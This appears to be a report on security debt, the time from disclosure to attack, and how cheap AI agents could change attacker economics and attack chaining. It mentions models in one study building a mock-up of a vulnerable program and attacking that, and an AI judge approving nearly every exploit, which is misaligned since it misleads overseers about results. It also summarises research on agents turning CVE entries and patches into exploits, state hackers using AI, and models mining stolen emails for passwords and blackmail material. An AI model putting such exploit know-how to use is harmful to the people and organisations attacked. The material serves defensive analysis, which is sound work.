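Verizon and Qualys mainly blame the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and the number of copies of these flaws in Qualys's data rose by 78%. Teams don't seem to have become slower at the repairs they completed. The median time from detection to repair for those was 9 days in both years, and the average fell from 32 to 24 days.

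But volume can't be the whole explanation. It grew even faster the year before, by 145%, and organisations still closed a larger share of copies at every point on the curve. Qualys argues that teams reached the limit of their capacity between those two years. Verizon suggested that there may be a maximum speed for patching, a "speed of light", because about 60% of copies were still open a week after detection in all four years. However, one bad year is weak evidence of a general limit, and Qualys sells the automated patching it recommends as the solution.

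Organizations sometimes delay a patch deliberately because it can stop a system from working. Waiting can be sensible for any one machine, particularly if a failure is certain to annoy customers while an attack is only possible. Across thousands of machines, these delays create a long backlog of known flaws.

Qualys also points to old system designs, a lack of automatic patching and uncertainty about who is responsible as reasons some copies of a flaw stay open longest. The security team may find a flaw on a server that another department runs, or that nobody remembers setting up. Such machines can make the average repair time much longer than the median. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common framework for Java programs, the average was 266 days, more than five times the median.

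Sometimes a system's owner doesn't know that it contains the faulty software. Programs contain components written by other people, which contain further components. Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021, was in a small logging component used in a huge number of programs. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that teams couldn't patch it quickly because the component was buried under thousands of others. Teams that restricted outgoing network traffic gained time to look for it.

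Unsupported devices stay in use for more practical reasons. Many of the old routers in Verizon's example connect sensors at remote sites and would be hard for even a well-meaning owner to replace. Verizon recommends separating them from the rest of the network in the meantime.

Software makers also have a backlog. Companies with well-developed testing took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in the three most common categories, and over 13 months to fix half of those caused by failing to check input properly. Verizon found listed flaws involving memory-handling errors in 89% of organisations, although a well-known article explained how to exploit this type of weakness in 1996.

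### Whether AI-written code adds to the debt

AI tools let developers write code faster, so they could add flaws faster than anyone fixes them. Chris Wysopal, Veracode's chief security evangelist, makes roughly this argument in Veracode (2026), which reports a 36% one-year rise in flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) found that 60% of organisations had such flaws that were more than a year old.

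Dangerous debt is growing, but these numbers don't show that AI-written code is the cause. Cyentia reports that the overall rate of flaws fell slightly while the debt rose, and a surge of unusually bad code would probably have raised that rate. Most of the severe debt is also in open-source and other outside components, not in code that Veracode's customers wrote. AI may still have contributed to the debt in those components, since coding tools can add components to a program and the people who write components also use AI.

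According to GitGuardian, Claude Code's rate of leaked secrets fell to about the human level by the end of 2025, but the rate of flaws in program logic may not fall in the same way. Even if AI makes no more mistakes per line than people do, a company that produces twice as much code will have about twice as many flaws to fix, and its security debt will grow unless it can also fix them twice as fast.

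The flaws that AI finds in older programs also add to the debt. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because reports of flaws multiply while the capacity to fix them barely grows. It lists cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, among the projects that had to close a reporting programme because of the backlog. Verizon advises organisations to prepare for a large number of patches as researchers disclose the flaws AI has found. It also expects AI to help developers catch flaws before release, but leaves open whether AI will be as good at fixing flaws as at finding them.

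## Public exploit data and the time from disclosure to attack

Organisations learn which flaws to fix from public records, and attackers can read the same records. Defenders therefore have limited time to fix a flaw after it is announced and before the first attack. AI agents could shorten that time if they can work out from the announcement how to exploit the flaw.

### What becomes public

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey written partly at NIST, describes how software flaws are usually disclosed. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details come out. The maker then publishes the patch with an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to do about it.

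The flaw also gets an entry in CVE, a catalogue that MITRE maintains, with a unique identifier so that scanners, advisories and patches can all refer to the same flaw. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) explains that US and EU databases add further information to these entries, and that researchers often build a demonstration to show in a controlled setting that the flaw is real. Defenders can use the demonstration to check whether their own systems are vulnerable and whether the patch worked. Checking the patch matters because about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in one study that Lbath and colleagues cite didn't fully remove the flaw.

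VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* (2026), from a company that sells exploit data, counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws with 2025 identifiers. AI-generated code contributed to the rise in exploits, but much of it didn't work or was fake. By the end of 2025, attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws.

Lists of exploited flaws help defenders find that 1%. CISA's list, with about 1,500 entries, is the best known, but others are much longer. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) gives March 2026 totals of 4,621 for VulnCheck's list and 6,810 for VulnDB, a commercial database that Jericho works on. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against VulnCheck's decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

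### Severity and likelihood

Most catalogue entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, which doesn't measure how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, so a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance.

Two flaws from 2023 show why defenders want both numbers. One was in a payments plugin for WordPress, the website software, and the other was in network devices made by Fortinet. Both had a severity score of 9.8, so severity alone gave defenders no reason to patch one before the other. But according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, attackers began using the WordPress flaw the day after an exploit became public, and took almost three months to start on the Fortinet one. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation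 timelines* explains that the WordPress flaw was simple enough for automated attacks, whereas an attacker on the Fortinet device had to get past several layers of memory protection.

EPSS is trained on past attacks, most of them by people who avoided difficult exploits. If agents make those exploits easy to carry out, EPSS could underestimate the danger from flaws like the Fortinet one until it has been trained on enough new attacks.

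### How soon attacks begin

The most quoted series comes from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates intrusions. Its "time to exploit" is the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack. A negative figure means that, on average, the attack came first. The average was 63 days in 2018, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023. It fell to -1 day in 2024 and an estimated -7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In Mandiant's own summary, *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) took the latest figure to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

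The average time from patch to first attack includes flaws that attackers used before a patch existed (zero-days), so it can be negative even if attackers have become no quicker to exploit known flaws. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, starting on seven of them 25 days before the patch and on the other three 35 days after it. The average is (7 × -25 + 3 × 35) / 10 = -7 days, although attackers took five weeks to start on the three flaws that already had a patch. If attackers switch to using more zero-days, the average falls further, even if they take as long as before to exploit known flaws. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, 97 were zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, near the top of the range of 60 to 100 a year over the previous five years.

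The average is an even poorer guide to old flaws. It counts each flaw once, at its first known attack, however many victims follow. A flaw that attackers have used every day since 2021 adds nothing to the 2025 figure. The 2023 sample also contained only flaws disclosed that year, so it couldn't include any that attackers first used in 2025. According to prog.world, Mandiant left out 15 flaws with unusually long delays, and including them would have raised the 2023 average from 5 days to 47.

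VulnCheck measures a flaw's age from the day its CVE entry appears. Garrity (2026) explains in *State of Exploitation 2026* that this date stands in for when defenders often learn of a flaw. VulnCheck also includes old flaws if the first evidence of an attack is recent, which makes its series more useful for judging the stock of weaknesses. The table gives each flaw's age when that evidence appeared.

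| Time since the CVE entry | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 13% | 11% |

The median fell from 120 days to 80, and VulnCheck concluded that attackers seem to be getting faster. The evidence for that is mixed. The share of flaws attacked before publication or within a month after it barely changed, from about 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But the rate of attacks that began 1 to 31 days after publication nearly doubled, from 80 in all of 2025 to 75 in six months of 2026. Some of that increase may be due to entries being published sooner, so that attacks that would once have come before publication now come just after it. The rest would be a real acceleration, which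 one would expect if AI were helping attackers read new disclosures.

Other measures give very different figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* reports that the security company Flashpoint found the delay fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. Already disclosed flaws made up over 80% of Flashpoint's list, whereas new flaws made up 70% of Mandiant's 2023 sample. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's list fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in 2025. That figure partly measures how fast CISA works, since the list gives the date a flaw was added rather than the date it was first attacked.

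Jericho was responding to the most dramatic version, the Zero Day Clock website, which showed the time from disclosure to attack falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026. He objected that few people recorded exploitation systematically in 2018, so the data for the early years is incomplete, and that a CVE entry can be dated years after the real disclosure. One entry numbered 1999 is for a flaw that became public in 1983. Jericho works for Flashpoint, whose data competes with the data behind the clock, but anyone can check his point about dates, which also applies to VulnCheck's series.

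Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records, with more than 300,000 CVE entries, and concluded that the time from disclosure to attack "has not shifted noticeably so far". The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but attackers haven't kept pace. VulnCheck added 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while new CVE entries grew by 45%. Of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Many first attacks come months or years after disclosure, though, so attackers may yet exploit more of the 2026 flaws.

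### Whether models can write exploits from public records

*FORGE* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which agents built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 disclosed flaws (87%) when they had the CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-3.5, several open models and ordinary vulnerability scanners exploited none. The sample was tiny and the models are now obsolete, but the gap shows how much the public descriptions helped the GPT-4 agents.

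Larger tests in 2025 gave lower success rates, mainly because the tasks were harder. CVE-Bench used 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agents exploited 13% of them when given descriptions of the flaws. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents, then tested the best three on 80 real web flaws. They did well on flaws in simple software libraries but kept failing when the target had several connected parts or required a login. Agents often ran their exploit code without triggering the flaw.

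CVE-GENIE, the system in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), was tested on the largest sample, 841 flaws. It read each CVE entry, rebuilt the vulnerable program on a test machine and wrote an exploit. It succeeded on 51% of the flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. An exploit counted as a success only if it obtained a hidden marker on the test machine. The check had to be strict because models sometimes built a mock-up of the vulnerable program and attacked that instead. When the developers tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, it accepted nearly every exploit, whether or not it was valid.

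According to *FORGE*, CVE-GENIE failed on 110 flaws because it couldn't set up the old program, and on another 198 because it ran out of time or money. A real attacker could spend more on a flaw that mattered, and wouldn't have to rebuild a program already running on the victim's machine. The 51% success rate may therefore understate what the same models could have done for a determined attacker. However, no security team was watching the test machines, which may have made the attacks easier.

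By 2026, agents could use patches to work out how to trigger some of the flaws they fixed. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) gave agents fixes for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked them to write a program that would trigger each flaw. They succeeded on 47 flaws at one setting and 56 at a higher setting, where each case took 19 minutes on average. The cost was $4 to $5 per case, including failures.

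Triggering a flaw is only an early step toward taking over a machine. *ExploitBench* (2026) measured how far AI models could get toward that on 41 patched bugs in V8, the engine that runs web pages' programs in the Chrome browser, with all of the browser's normal protections on. As of May 2026, public models reached the faulty code in nearly every case and could often crash the program, but they mostly got stuck soon after that. An unreleased model exploited 18 of the 41 bugs fully enough to run code of its choice.

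Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that by October, GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. The victim only had to click once. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and its developer can't cut off an attacker's access.

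A complete exploit for well-protected software therefore still costs far more than the few dollars reported in the earlier studies. *Aftershock* (2026), which tests whether an agent can turn Linux kernel patches into exploits for Android phones, set a limit of $1,250 per experiment. That is a lot to spend on attacking one small firm, but very little for an exploit that works on millions of phones.

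Attackers have started using AI to analyse CVE entries and test exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a state-sponsored group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts for this purpose. Google judged that managing such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI. Developers' safeguards partly limit this use, since *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* found that models frequently refuse such requests.

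### The argument for publishing less

If public records help attackers this much, one response is to publish fewer of them, or publish them later. The argument has four premises.

1. Public details make exploits easier to write. The 2024 experiment supports this directly.
2. AI can now write exploits quickly and cheaply. This is true for triggering many flaws, and increasingly true for full exploits.
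3. Defenders patch more slowly than that, as Qualys's data show.
4. Withholding details would slow attackers down more than it slowed defenders.

The first three are well supported, so the dispute is about the fourth. One objection is that the patch itself reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the program before and after the fix to see what changed, which is how the agents in *Patch-to-PoC* located the kernel flaws. A vague advisory hides the details from busy administrators but not from an agent that can read the code, and the maker can't withhold the patch as well without leaving everyone exposed.

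Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched may protect users less than it used to. Lbath and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure assumes nobody else is likely to find the same flaw during the 90 days. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held new flaws in a year. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about, and whose agents found the exploit well before the public patch. This is a single case, but if it is typical, a long private period gives anyone who hears a rumour more time to attack, and makers would do better to shorten the period than to extend it.

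Without catalogue entries, defenders couldn't scan for flaws systematically, and without lists of exploited flaws they would have to treat every patch as equally urgent, even as the number of patches grows quickly. US agencies also need published evidence of exploitation to follow CISA's latest directive, which, as VulnCheck describes it, recommends patching within as little as three days when there is such evidence or other signs of high risk.

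The case for withholding demonstrations is stronger than for the other records, because a demonstration saves an attacker the most work. Mandiant's figures for 2023 are ambiguous on this. It found no consistent relationship between the release of an exploit and the start of attacks, and 72% of the flaws with a public exploit had no known attacks. But prog.world reports that among 41 flaws with a public exploit, attacks followed the exploit's release in 75% of cases. The exploit may have prompted those attacks, or attackers and researchers may have been interested in the same flaws. The data also come from a time when most attackers couldn't have an exploit written for them in twenty minutes. As that becomes easier, withholding a demonstration delays attackers less. It also hinders defenders less, since they can have their own agents write one.

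Open-source projects could reduce the risk seen in the Firefox case by keeping a fix private until the release is ready, or by releasing it sooner. Neither would hide anything users need, because a fix that is visible in the code but not yet released helps attackers without protecting users. The risk is harder to reduce on phones, because Android makers have to adapt a kernel fix that is already public and send it to their own customers.

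## Why most weaknesses were never used, and what cheap labour changes

Attackers use only a small fraction of the weaknesses available to them. By the end of 2025 they had used about 1% of that year's software flaws, and most people who reuse passwords don't lose an account in a given year. Researchers who study the economics of cybercrime say this is mainly because an attack that would work may still cost more than it earns. If they are right, AI agents that work for a few dollars could lead attackers to use many of the weaknesses they now neglect.

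### The share of flaws that attackers ever use

Estimates of the share of flaws that have been exploited run from 0.2% to 6%, largely because researchers count different things. The lowest figure is for mass attacks and comes from *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), which cites evidence that attackers on the web concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws then in public databases. CISA's list of exploited flaws had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, under 0.75% of all published flaws according to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026). *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) combined several such lists with other sightings, some from Telegram channels. By November 2026 it had evidence of exploitation for 3,690 flaws with CVE entries, or at most 1.2% of the 300,000-plus entries that Lbath and colleagues examined. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses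 in the Wild* (2024) quotes 2%. The 6% is from Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, which counts every flaw with any recorded exploitation.

Even among the flaws that attackers do use, most affect few organisations. Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws affected more than a tenth of organisations, which works out at fewer than 3 in every 1,000 published flaws.

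All these figures exclude attacks that nobody noticed. They also overstate the opportunity attackers have left unused, because many flaws are in programs that hardly anyone runs, and an exploit for such a program is not worth writing even if the labour is free.

### Why attackers left the rest alone

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, started from a similar puzzle about people. Nearly everyone reused passwords and many ignored updates, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, the share should have been much higher. Their explanation is that someone who attacks millions of people can't look for each person's weakest link. He has to pick one method and use it on everybody, and it pays only if

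(chance that the bank or website doesn't stop the theft) × (sum over all users of the chance of success × the gain) > cost of attacking them all.

They illustrate this with people who use their dog's name as a banking password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and software can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The method then opens one account for every million people the attacker tries. If 100 attackers use the same method, they all get into the same account and have to share what is in it. The owner of a badly protected account is therefore fairly safe as long as few other people make the same mistake. *Small World* makes the more general point that several attackers working through one population always extract less in total than a single attacker would.

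Attackers could avoid the wasted effort if they knew whom to attack. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calculated how hard that is. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds. The attacker must then find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the others. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. The required ratio is the break-even success rate divided by the share of worthwhile targets, so cheaper attempts make the sorting easier by lowering the break-even rate. If attempts cost a hundredth as much, the attacker would break even at one success in 2,000, and a feature five times as common would be enough.

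Known flaws involve a further cost, because somebody has to write an exploit before it can earn anything. In the model that Allodi and colleagues built, attackers keep using an old exploit while patches slowly reduce its supply of victims, and switch only when a new one would earn enough to justify the work. The best time to switch is

T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N]

Here C is the cost of writing the new exploit and r is the revenue from each machine, so C/r is the number of machines the attacker needs to recover that cost. N is the total number of machines, Δθ is the extra share that the new exploit would open, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The wait gets shorter as C falls, and once C is low enough for the bracket to equal 1, the attacker has no reason to wait.

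The researchers tested the model on attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. When a computer was attacked twice, 1,000 days apart, the second attack used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. Attackers also tended to use only one exploit for each version of a program, since a second would have given them access to the same machines. The exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was almost a copy of the first and so took almost no work to write. If AI makes most exploits that easy to write, attackers may start using several per program, though one pair of flaws is weak evidence for this.

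The records date from 2013 or earlier, and the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. But attackers still rely on old flaws. Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier.

Allodi and colleagues considered another explanation, that very few people can write exploits, but doubted it because many sellers compete in underground markets. Cheap, skilled AI labour would weaken either constraint. But so far, VulnCheck's figures don't show attackers using a larger share of flaws as AI helps find more of them.

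### Tailored attacks on small targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would let criminals tailor an attack to each of a million victims. They describe the value of an attack as

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

Criminals ignored obscure software because the cost of an attack doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

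To see whether a model could lower that cost, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54 of them. People checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19, three of which were highly severe. The model's work cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw, which the researchers thought was too much for so few users. The model also couldn't write working demonstrations of the flaws.

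Both of those limits applied to the models of early 2025. By 2026, agents were writing working exploits for much harder targets, such as the Firefox browser. Prices had been falling quickly even before then. GPT-4o mini found passwords in emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. The extension test also involved new flaws, which are harder to exploit than known flaws or leaked passwords.

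Scripts can already do credential stuffing, so agents add most after the login. Florêncio and Herley described a thief with 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords who wants to get into bank accounts. If 1% of the owners use the same password at their bank, and software can work out the bank username for 1%, the thief has about a 1 in 10 chance of opening even one bank account. They thought it impractical for a person to search a thousand accounts for hints, but an agent could do it.

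Carlini and colleagues tested AI models on some of this work. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a logged-in Facebook test account to read conversations, look at photos and send a message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a large bank's website to transfer $500, at a cost of $3, with a researcher passing its instructions to the browser. In a real theft, the bank would have asked the customer to confirm the new recipient, so the model would not have got the money.

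Models can also search stolen data. Carlini and colleagues ran one on half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company. The model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, and made fewer mistakes. The search cost $60 to $100 with the model and $1.50 with the tool. A more expensive model worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could have used.

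### How many targets become worth attacking

A profit-seeking attacker goes after a target when the expected take, v, exceeds the cost, c. The expected take allows for the chance of failure. The cost includes everything the attacker spends on that target, from finding it to turning what he steals into money.

What happens when c falls depends on how many targets there are at each value. Nobody has measured this, so the example below uses invented figures. Suppose that about K/v targets are worth more than v dollars, up to a largest take, vmax, of $1,000,000. There are then about ten times as many targets worth more than $100 as targets worth more than $1,000. The density of targets at value v is K/v², and integrating (v − c) × K/v² from c to vmax gives the attackers' total net take:

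K × (ln(vmax/c) − 1 + c/vmax)

The table shows what happens if K is 1,000,000 and agents reduce the cost per target from $1,000 to $10.

| | Cost of $1,000 | Cost of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets worth attacking | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Total take | $6.9 million | $11.5 million |
| Total spent on attacks | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Net take | $5.9 million | $10.5 million |
| Average take per target | about $6,900 | about $115 |

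Cheap labour makes about 100 times as many targets worth attacking, but the net take rises only about 1.8 times because the most valuable targets were already worth attacking at the old cost. The new targets make up 99% of the targets at the new cost and provide 40% of the total take. Cheap labour therefore mostly harms people and small organisations that attackers used to ignore because they were too poor.

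What attackers gain is a poor measure of that harm, because their victims can lose much more. If each attack also cost its target $500 to clean up, total losses would rise from $7.4 million to $61.5 million.

Other distributions give very different results for the same fall in cost:

| Targets worth more than v | Increase in targets worth attacking | Increase in net take |
|---|---|---|
| K/√v (a few targets hold most of the value) | about 10 times | 6% |
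| K/v | about 100 times | about 1.8 times |
| K/v² (small targets hold most of the value) | about 10,000 times | about 100 times |

Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that value is often concentrated in a few people, so attackers who must spend effort on each victim skip nearly everyone else. That would favour the first row.

These calculations assume that the attacker can tell in advance what each target is worth. An attacker who can't tell has to attack everyone or no one. If the least valuable target in the K/v example is worth $1, there are a million targets and the average take is $13.80. Attacking them all at $1,000 each would lose nearly $1 billion, but at $10 each it would make a profit of $3.8 million. For this attacker, a falling cost makes no difference until it drops below the average take. Then everyone becomes a target at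 once, including people who had been safe because others were more careful.

Lower costs would also attract more attackers, who would often break into the same accounts. That would reduce each attacker's profit but wouldn't help the victims.

Turning access into money may be the hardest cost to reduce. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Even a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. If agents reduce the cost of a break-in from $1,000 to $10 but cashing out still costs $500, the full cost falls from $1,500 to $510, and the number of worthwhile targets in the K/v example rises about threefold instead of a hundredfold.

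Carlini and colleagues expected models to help with extortion too, for example by finding material for blackmail or setting each ransom according to what is on the victim's computer. Such attacks don't depend on a bank failing to stop a transfer, but the victim still has to agree to pay.

### Persistence, parallel work and low cost

People who call AI agents tireless may mean that an agent keeps working on one target, that many agents can work at once, or that each attempt is cheap. Each of these advantages affects the risk differently.

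Persistence raises the chance of success against a single target, and human attackers seem to give up early. Ransbotham and Mitra studied attacks on 960 firms in 2006 and 2007 and found that immediate disclosure of a flaw led attackers to try more firms but make slightly fewer attempts overall. They suggested that attackers check many firms quickly and move on when they find countermeasures. An agent can keep trying other methods on the same target, which matters most when an attack has several steps and the agent can retry the one that failed. But repeating an attempt that can't work gains nothing, and many login pages block an account after a few wrong guesses.

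If each target takes eight hours, one person needs more than a year to try 300 targets, while 300 agents working in parallel need eight hours. The agents can finish before the owners change their passwords or install a patch. But if each agent costs as much per hour as the person, any target that was unprofitable for the person remains unprofitable.

Low cost makes new targets worthwhile. Scripts already had all three advantages for routine work, and agents extend them to work that requires judgement.

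An attacker who can afford many attempts doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and 300 targets, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success and can expect about three. Trying all 300 would cost $300,000 at $1,000 per target, but only $3,000 at $10 per target.

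The attempts are often not independent, because many organisations use the same software, email provider or security product. Suppose all 300 targets use the same product, and a method has a 10% chance of getting past it. If it does, each target has a 10% chance of being breached. If it doesn't, none can be. The average success rate is still 1% and the expected number of successes is still three, but the chance of at least one success drops from 95% to about 10%. With a shared defence, the attacker usually gets nothing but occasionally breaks into about 30 organisations at once.

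Agents can also share weaknesses. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested agents that already had access to one machine in a laboratory network and had to reach others. The agents often failed, partly because of recurring errors in handling credentials. If every copy of an agent makes the same error, 300 copies may do little better than one.

More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an attack. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, after which a shared defence blocks all further attempts. The attacker's chance of getting in anywhere is about 50% after 300 attempts, and further attempts can't raise it above 50%. Herley observed that attacks on millions of people are easy to see and attract both defenders and competitors. Agents could make detection harder by varying each attack, so that organisations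 learn less from each other's alarms about what to look for.

### Attackers who are not seeking profit

Florêncio and Herley left out attackers motivated by curiosity, revenge or fame, and Carlini and colleagues concentrated on criminals who want money. Spies, activists and vandals also attack computers, and the difficulty of cashing out does little to stop them. Herley noted that these attackers have often succeeded as soon as they get in. If agents cut the cost of a break-in from $1,000 to $10, such attackers need to spend only the $10, while a criminal who wants money must still spend $500 on cashing out. A small water company with nothing worth stealing could be a valuable target for somebody who wants to cut off the water.

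Carlini and colleagues doubted that the models of 2025 would help governments much, because governments could already pay for skilled people. A small group with a grievance and little money would gain more. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't seeking profit either, so they had no reason to ignore the credentials they found just because those might sell for little.

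## How separate weaknesses combine into one attack

An attacker may need only a reused password to get into one person's email account, but stealing a company's research data usually requires getting through several machines, and a weakness that opens one may be useless on the next. Chaining means joining such weaknesses into one attack path. The fourth premise of the argument is that AI agents can do this even when each weakness is minor on its own.

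### Preconditions and results

Every step in an attack has a precondition, the access the intruder must already have, and a result, the access the step provides. An intruder can take a step only when earlier steps have provided all the access it requires. A flaw that lets an intruder read files doesn't help with a step that requires running commands. But if one of those files contains a password, the intruder can use it for a step that requires only a login.

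In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often known flaws can be combined into one attack. They had AI agents attack 239 flaws separately and recorded what access each exploit needed and what it provided. Then they built chains of three flaws, one in each layer of a simulated company network, and gave an agent instructions for exploiting each flaw. When they chose the flaws at random, only 4% of the chains worked from end to end. The share rose to 43.5% when they chose flaws that each supplied the kind of access the next one required, and to 60% when they also checked practical conditions, such as whether the network would let an exploit's return connection through.

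Most random combinations of flaws are useless to an intruder, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with ten weaknesses in each of three layers has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible chains that use one from each layer. If 4% of them worked, an intruder would have 40 to choose from, though this figure is only an illustration because real weaknesses aren't scattered at random. A defender who examined the 30 weaknesses one at a time wouldn't see any of those 40 chains.

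### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a map of these dependencies. Its points are things an intruder might obtain, such as a password or control of a machine, and its arrows are the steps that lead from one to another. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) credits Phillips and Swiler with introducing the idea to security research. Sheyner and colleagues then generated the graphs automatically with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for any that break a stated rule. This is difficult because the number of states doubles with each condition that can be true or false, such as whether the intruder controls the mail server. A network with 30 such conditions has more than a billion possible states.

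MulVAL, a later system, uses logical rules so that it can handle larger networks. Under a typical rule, an intruder who can run programs on machine A can also run them on machine B if A can reach B and B has a flaw that works over the network. MulVAL applies its rules until they yield nothing new, so it only has to record which of the 30 conditions the intruder can bring about, and how. This shortcut assumes that an intruder never loses access already gained, but restarting a machine can end an intruder's access.

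The small example below has five weaknesses. The intruder starts outside the company and wants its customer records.

| Weakness | Severity on its own | Access needed | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a test server | Critical | None | Control of the test server, which connects to nothing else |
| Flaw in the public website | Medium | None | An account on the internal network |
| Employee's reused password | Medium | None | An account on the internal network |
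| Administrator's password saved in a shared folder | Low | An account on the internal network | The administrator's password |
| Database that asks for no second proof of identity | Low | The administrator's password | The customer records |

Two paths lead to the records, one starting at the website and the other with the reused password. Both go through the shared folder. Repairing the critical flaw in the test server closes neither path, and repairing the website closes only one. Deleting the saved password closes both, provided the company also changes it in case somebody has already copied it.

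A team that works through its weaknesses in order of severity would get to the shared folder near the end. Dos Santos quotes the security specialist John Lambert on this habit: "Defenders think in lists; attackers think in graphs." In a company network that dos Santos simulated, three weaknesses rated medium became critical once a graph showed that they led to control of the whole network.

The critical flaw still needs repair, because it would give attackers a third way in if somebody later connected the test server to the internal network. A graph also includes only what its makers know about. If nobody has noticed the saved password, the graph will show no path to the records.

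### How retries change the odds

Suppose an attack takes four steps and each attempt at a step works half the time. An intruder who tries each step once completes the attack with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the intruder can try each step up to five times, the chance of getting through one step is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, and the chance of completing all four is 0.969⁴, or about 88%.

If the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, they will notice about 31% of these attacks. The table assumes that they stop the intruder as soon as they notice anything.

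| Chance of noticing each attempt | Attack succeeds unnoticed | Defenders notice | Attack fails unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| 5% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| 20% | 19% | 79% | 2% |

Detecting an attack helps only if somebody acts on it. If nobody reads the defenders' alerts, the intruder's chance of success stays at 88% in every row.

These figures assume that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next try, that success at one step doesn't change the odds at another, and that every attempt has the same chance of raising an alarm, whether or not it works. The first assumption is the most doubtful. If each step "works half the time" because half of all networks have the flaw it needs, an intruder who fails a step once on a given network will fail it all five times. The chance of completing all four steps then stays at 6% however many attempts the intruder makes.

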